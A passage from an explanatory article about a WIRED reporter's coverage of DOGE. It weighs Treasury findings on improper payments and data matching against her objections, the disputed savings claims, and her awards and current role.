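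The case for joining up government data is stronger than its association with DOGE might suggest. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Defendants' Report in Support of Anticipated Motion* (2025), government lawyers argued that the DOGE team would help agencies' systems work together and tackle improper payments, a problem GAO had raised for years. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found problems that such a team could work on. The law requires the Treasury to check whether people it pays owe the government money, but its system for international payments had never done this since it began in 2004. A search of two months of domestic payments found more than 560,000 payments, worth about $23 billion, with plainly invalid taxpayer numbers such as 999-99-9999. Most of that money may have gone to the right people, but without a valid number nobody can check whether they owe the government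 money.

Keeping data apart therefore has drawbacks, and separate databases contain plenty of errors too. But the inspector general's remedies were narrow, such as rejecting impossible taxpayer numbers and comparing payments with an existing list of debtors. Congress has already authorized that comparison, so Elliott's first objection, to undisclosed uses of data, does not rule it out. Her second objection applies to any data matching, and its strength depends on how carefully officials do the matching and how easily a person can get a mistake fixed. DOGE has a poor record on care. Fahrenthold and his colleagues found that the 13 largest savings on its public list were all wrong, and an early version had valued an $8 million contract at $8 billion.

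Musk wanted to halve a deficit of about $2 trillion, and Elliott agreed that agencies could be more efficient. In January 2026 DOGE's website still claimed $215 billion in savings, although total federal spending had risen. Some cuts were real. DOGE did cancel one USAID technology contract, for instance, but Fahrenthold found that this saved less than a tenth of the $312 million DOGE claimed.

Elliott's deeper complaint is about efficiency as a goal. When she worked in international development, donors loved the word because they didn't want to waste money. She came to think people should always ask, "efficient for whom?" A cheap program can give poor results, and some protections, such as keeping data separate, are inefficient by design. Her question is a good one, but the answer doesn't always favor her side, since taxpayers also lose when the government pays a bill twice or fails to collect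 a debt.

### Awards and present role

Elliott received recognition by name for the engineers story. Roush (2026) reported in February 2026 that the story was part of WIRED's finalist entry for the National Magazine Award in public interest. The magazine received four nominations that year, according to ASME's *National Magazine Awards 2026 Nominations Announced* (2026). "Digital Coup" was a finalist in the 2025 Online Journalism Awards.

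Other honors went to the whole newsroom. Hillman Foundation's *Inside the DOGE Takeover of the Federal Government* (2026) announced that WIRED had won its prize for magazine journalism. The foundation had earlier given the magazine its monthly Sidney Award. Hillman Foundation's *WIRED wins March Sidney for Agenda-Setting Coverage of DOGE* praised the magazine for revealing that DOGE "operatives" had read/write access to Treasury payment "systems," but GAO later found that only one employee had write access, and to only one system.

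The latest dated confirmation of Elliott's job is from January 20, 2026, when WBUR introduced her as a WIRED reporter covering platforms and power. The *Columbia Journalism Review* credited her DOGE stories again that June but did not give her current position.
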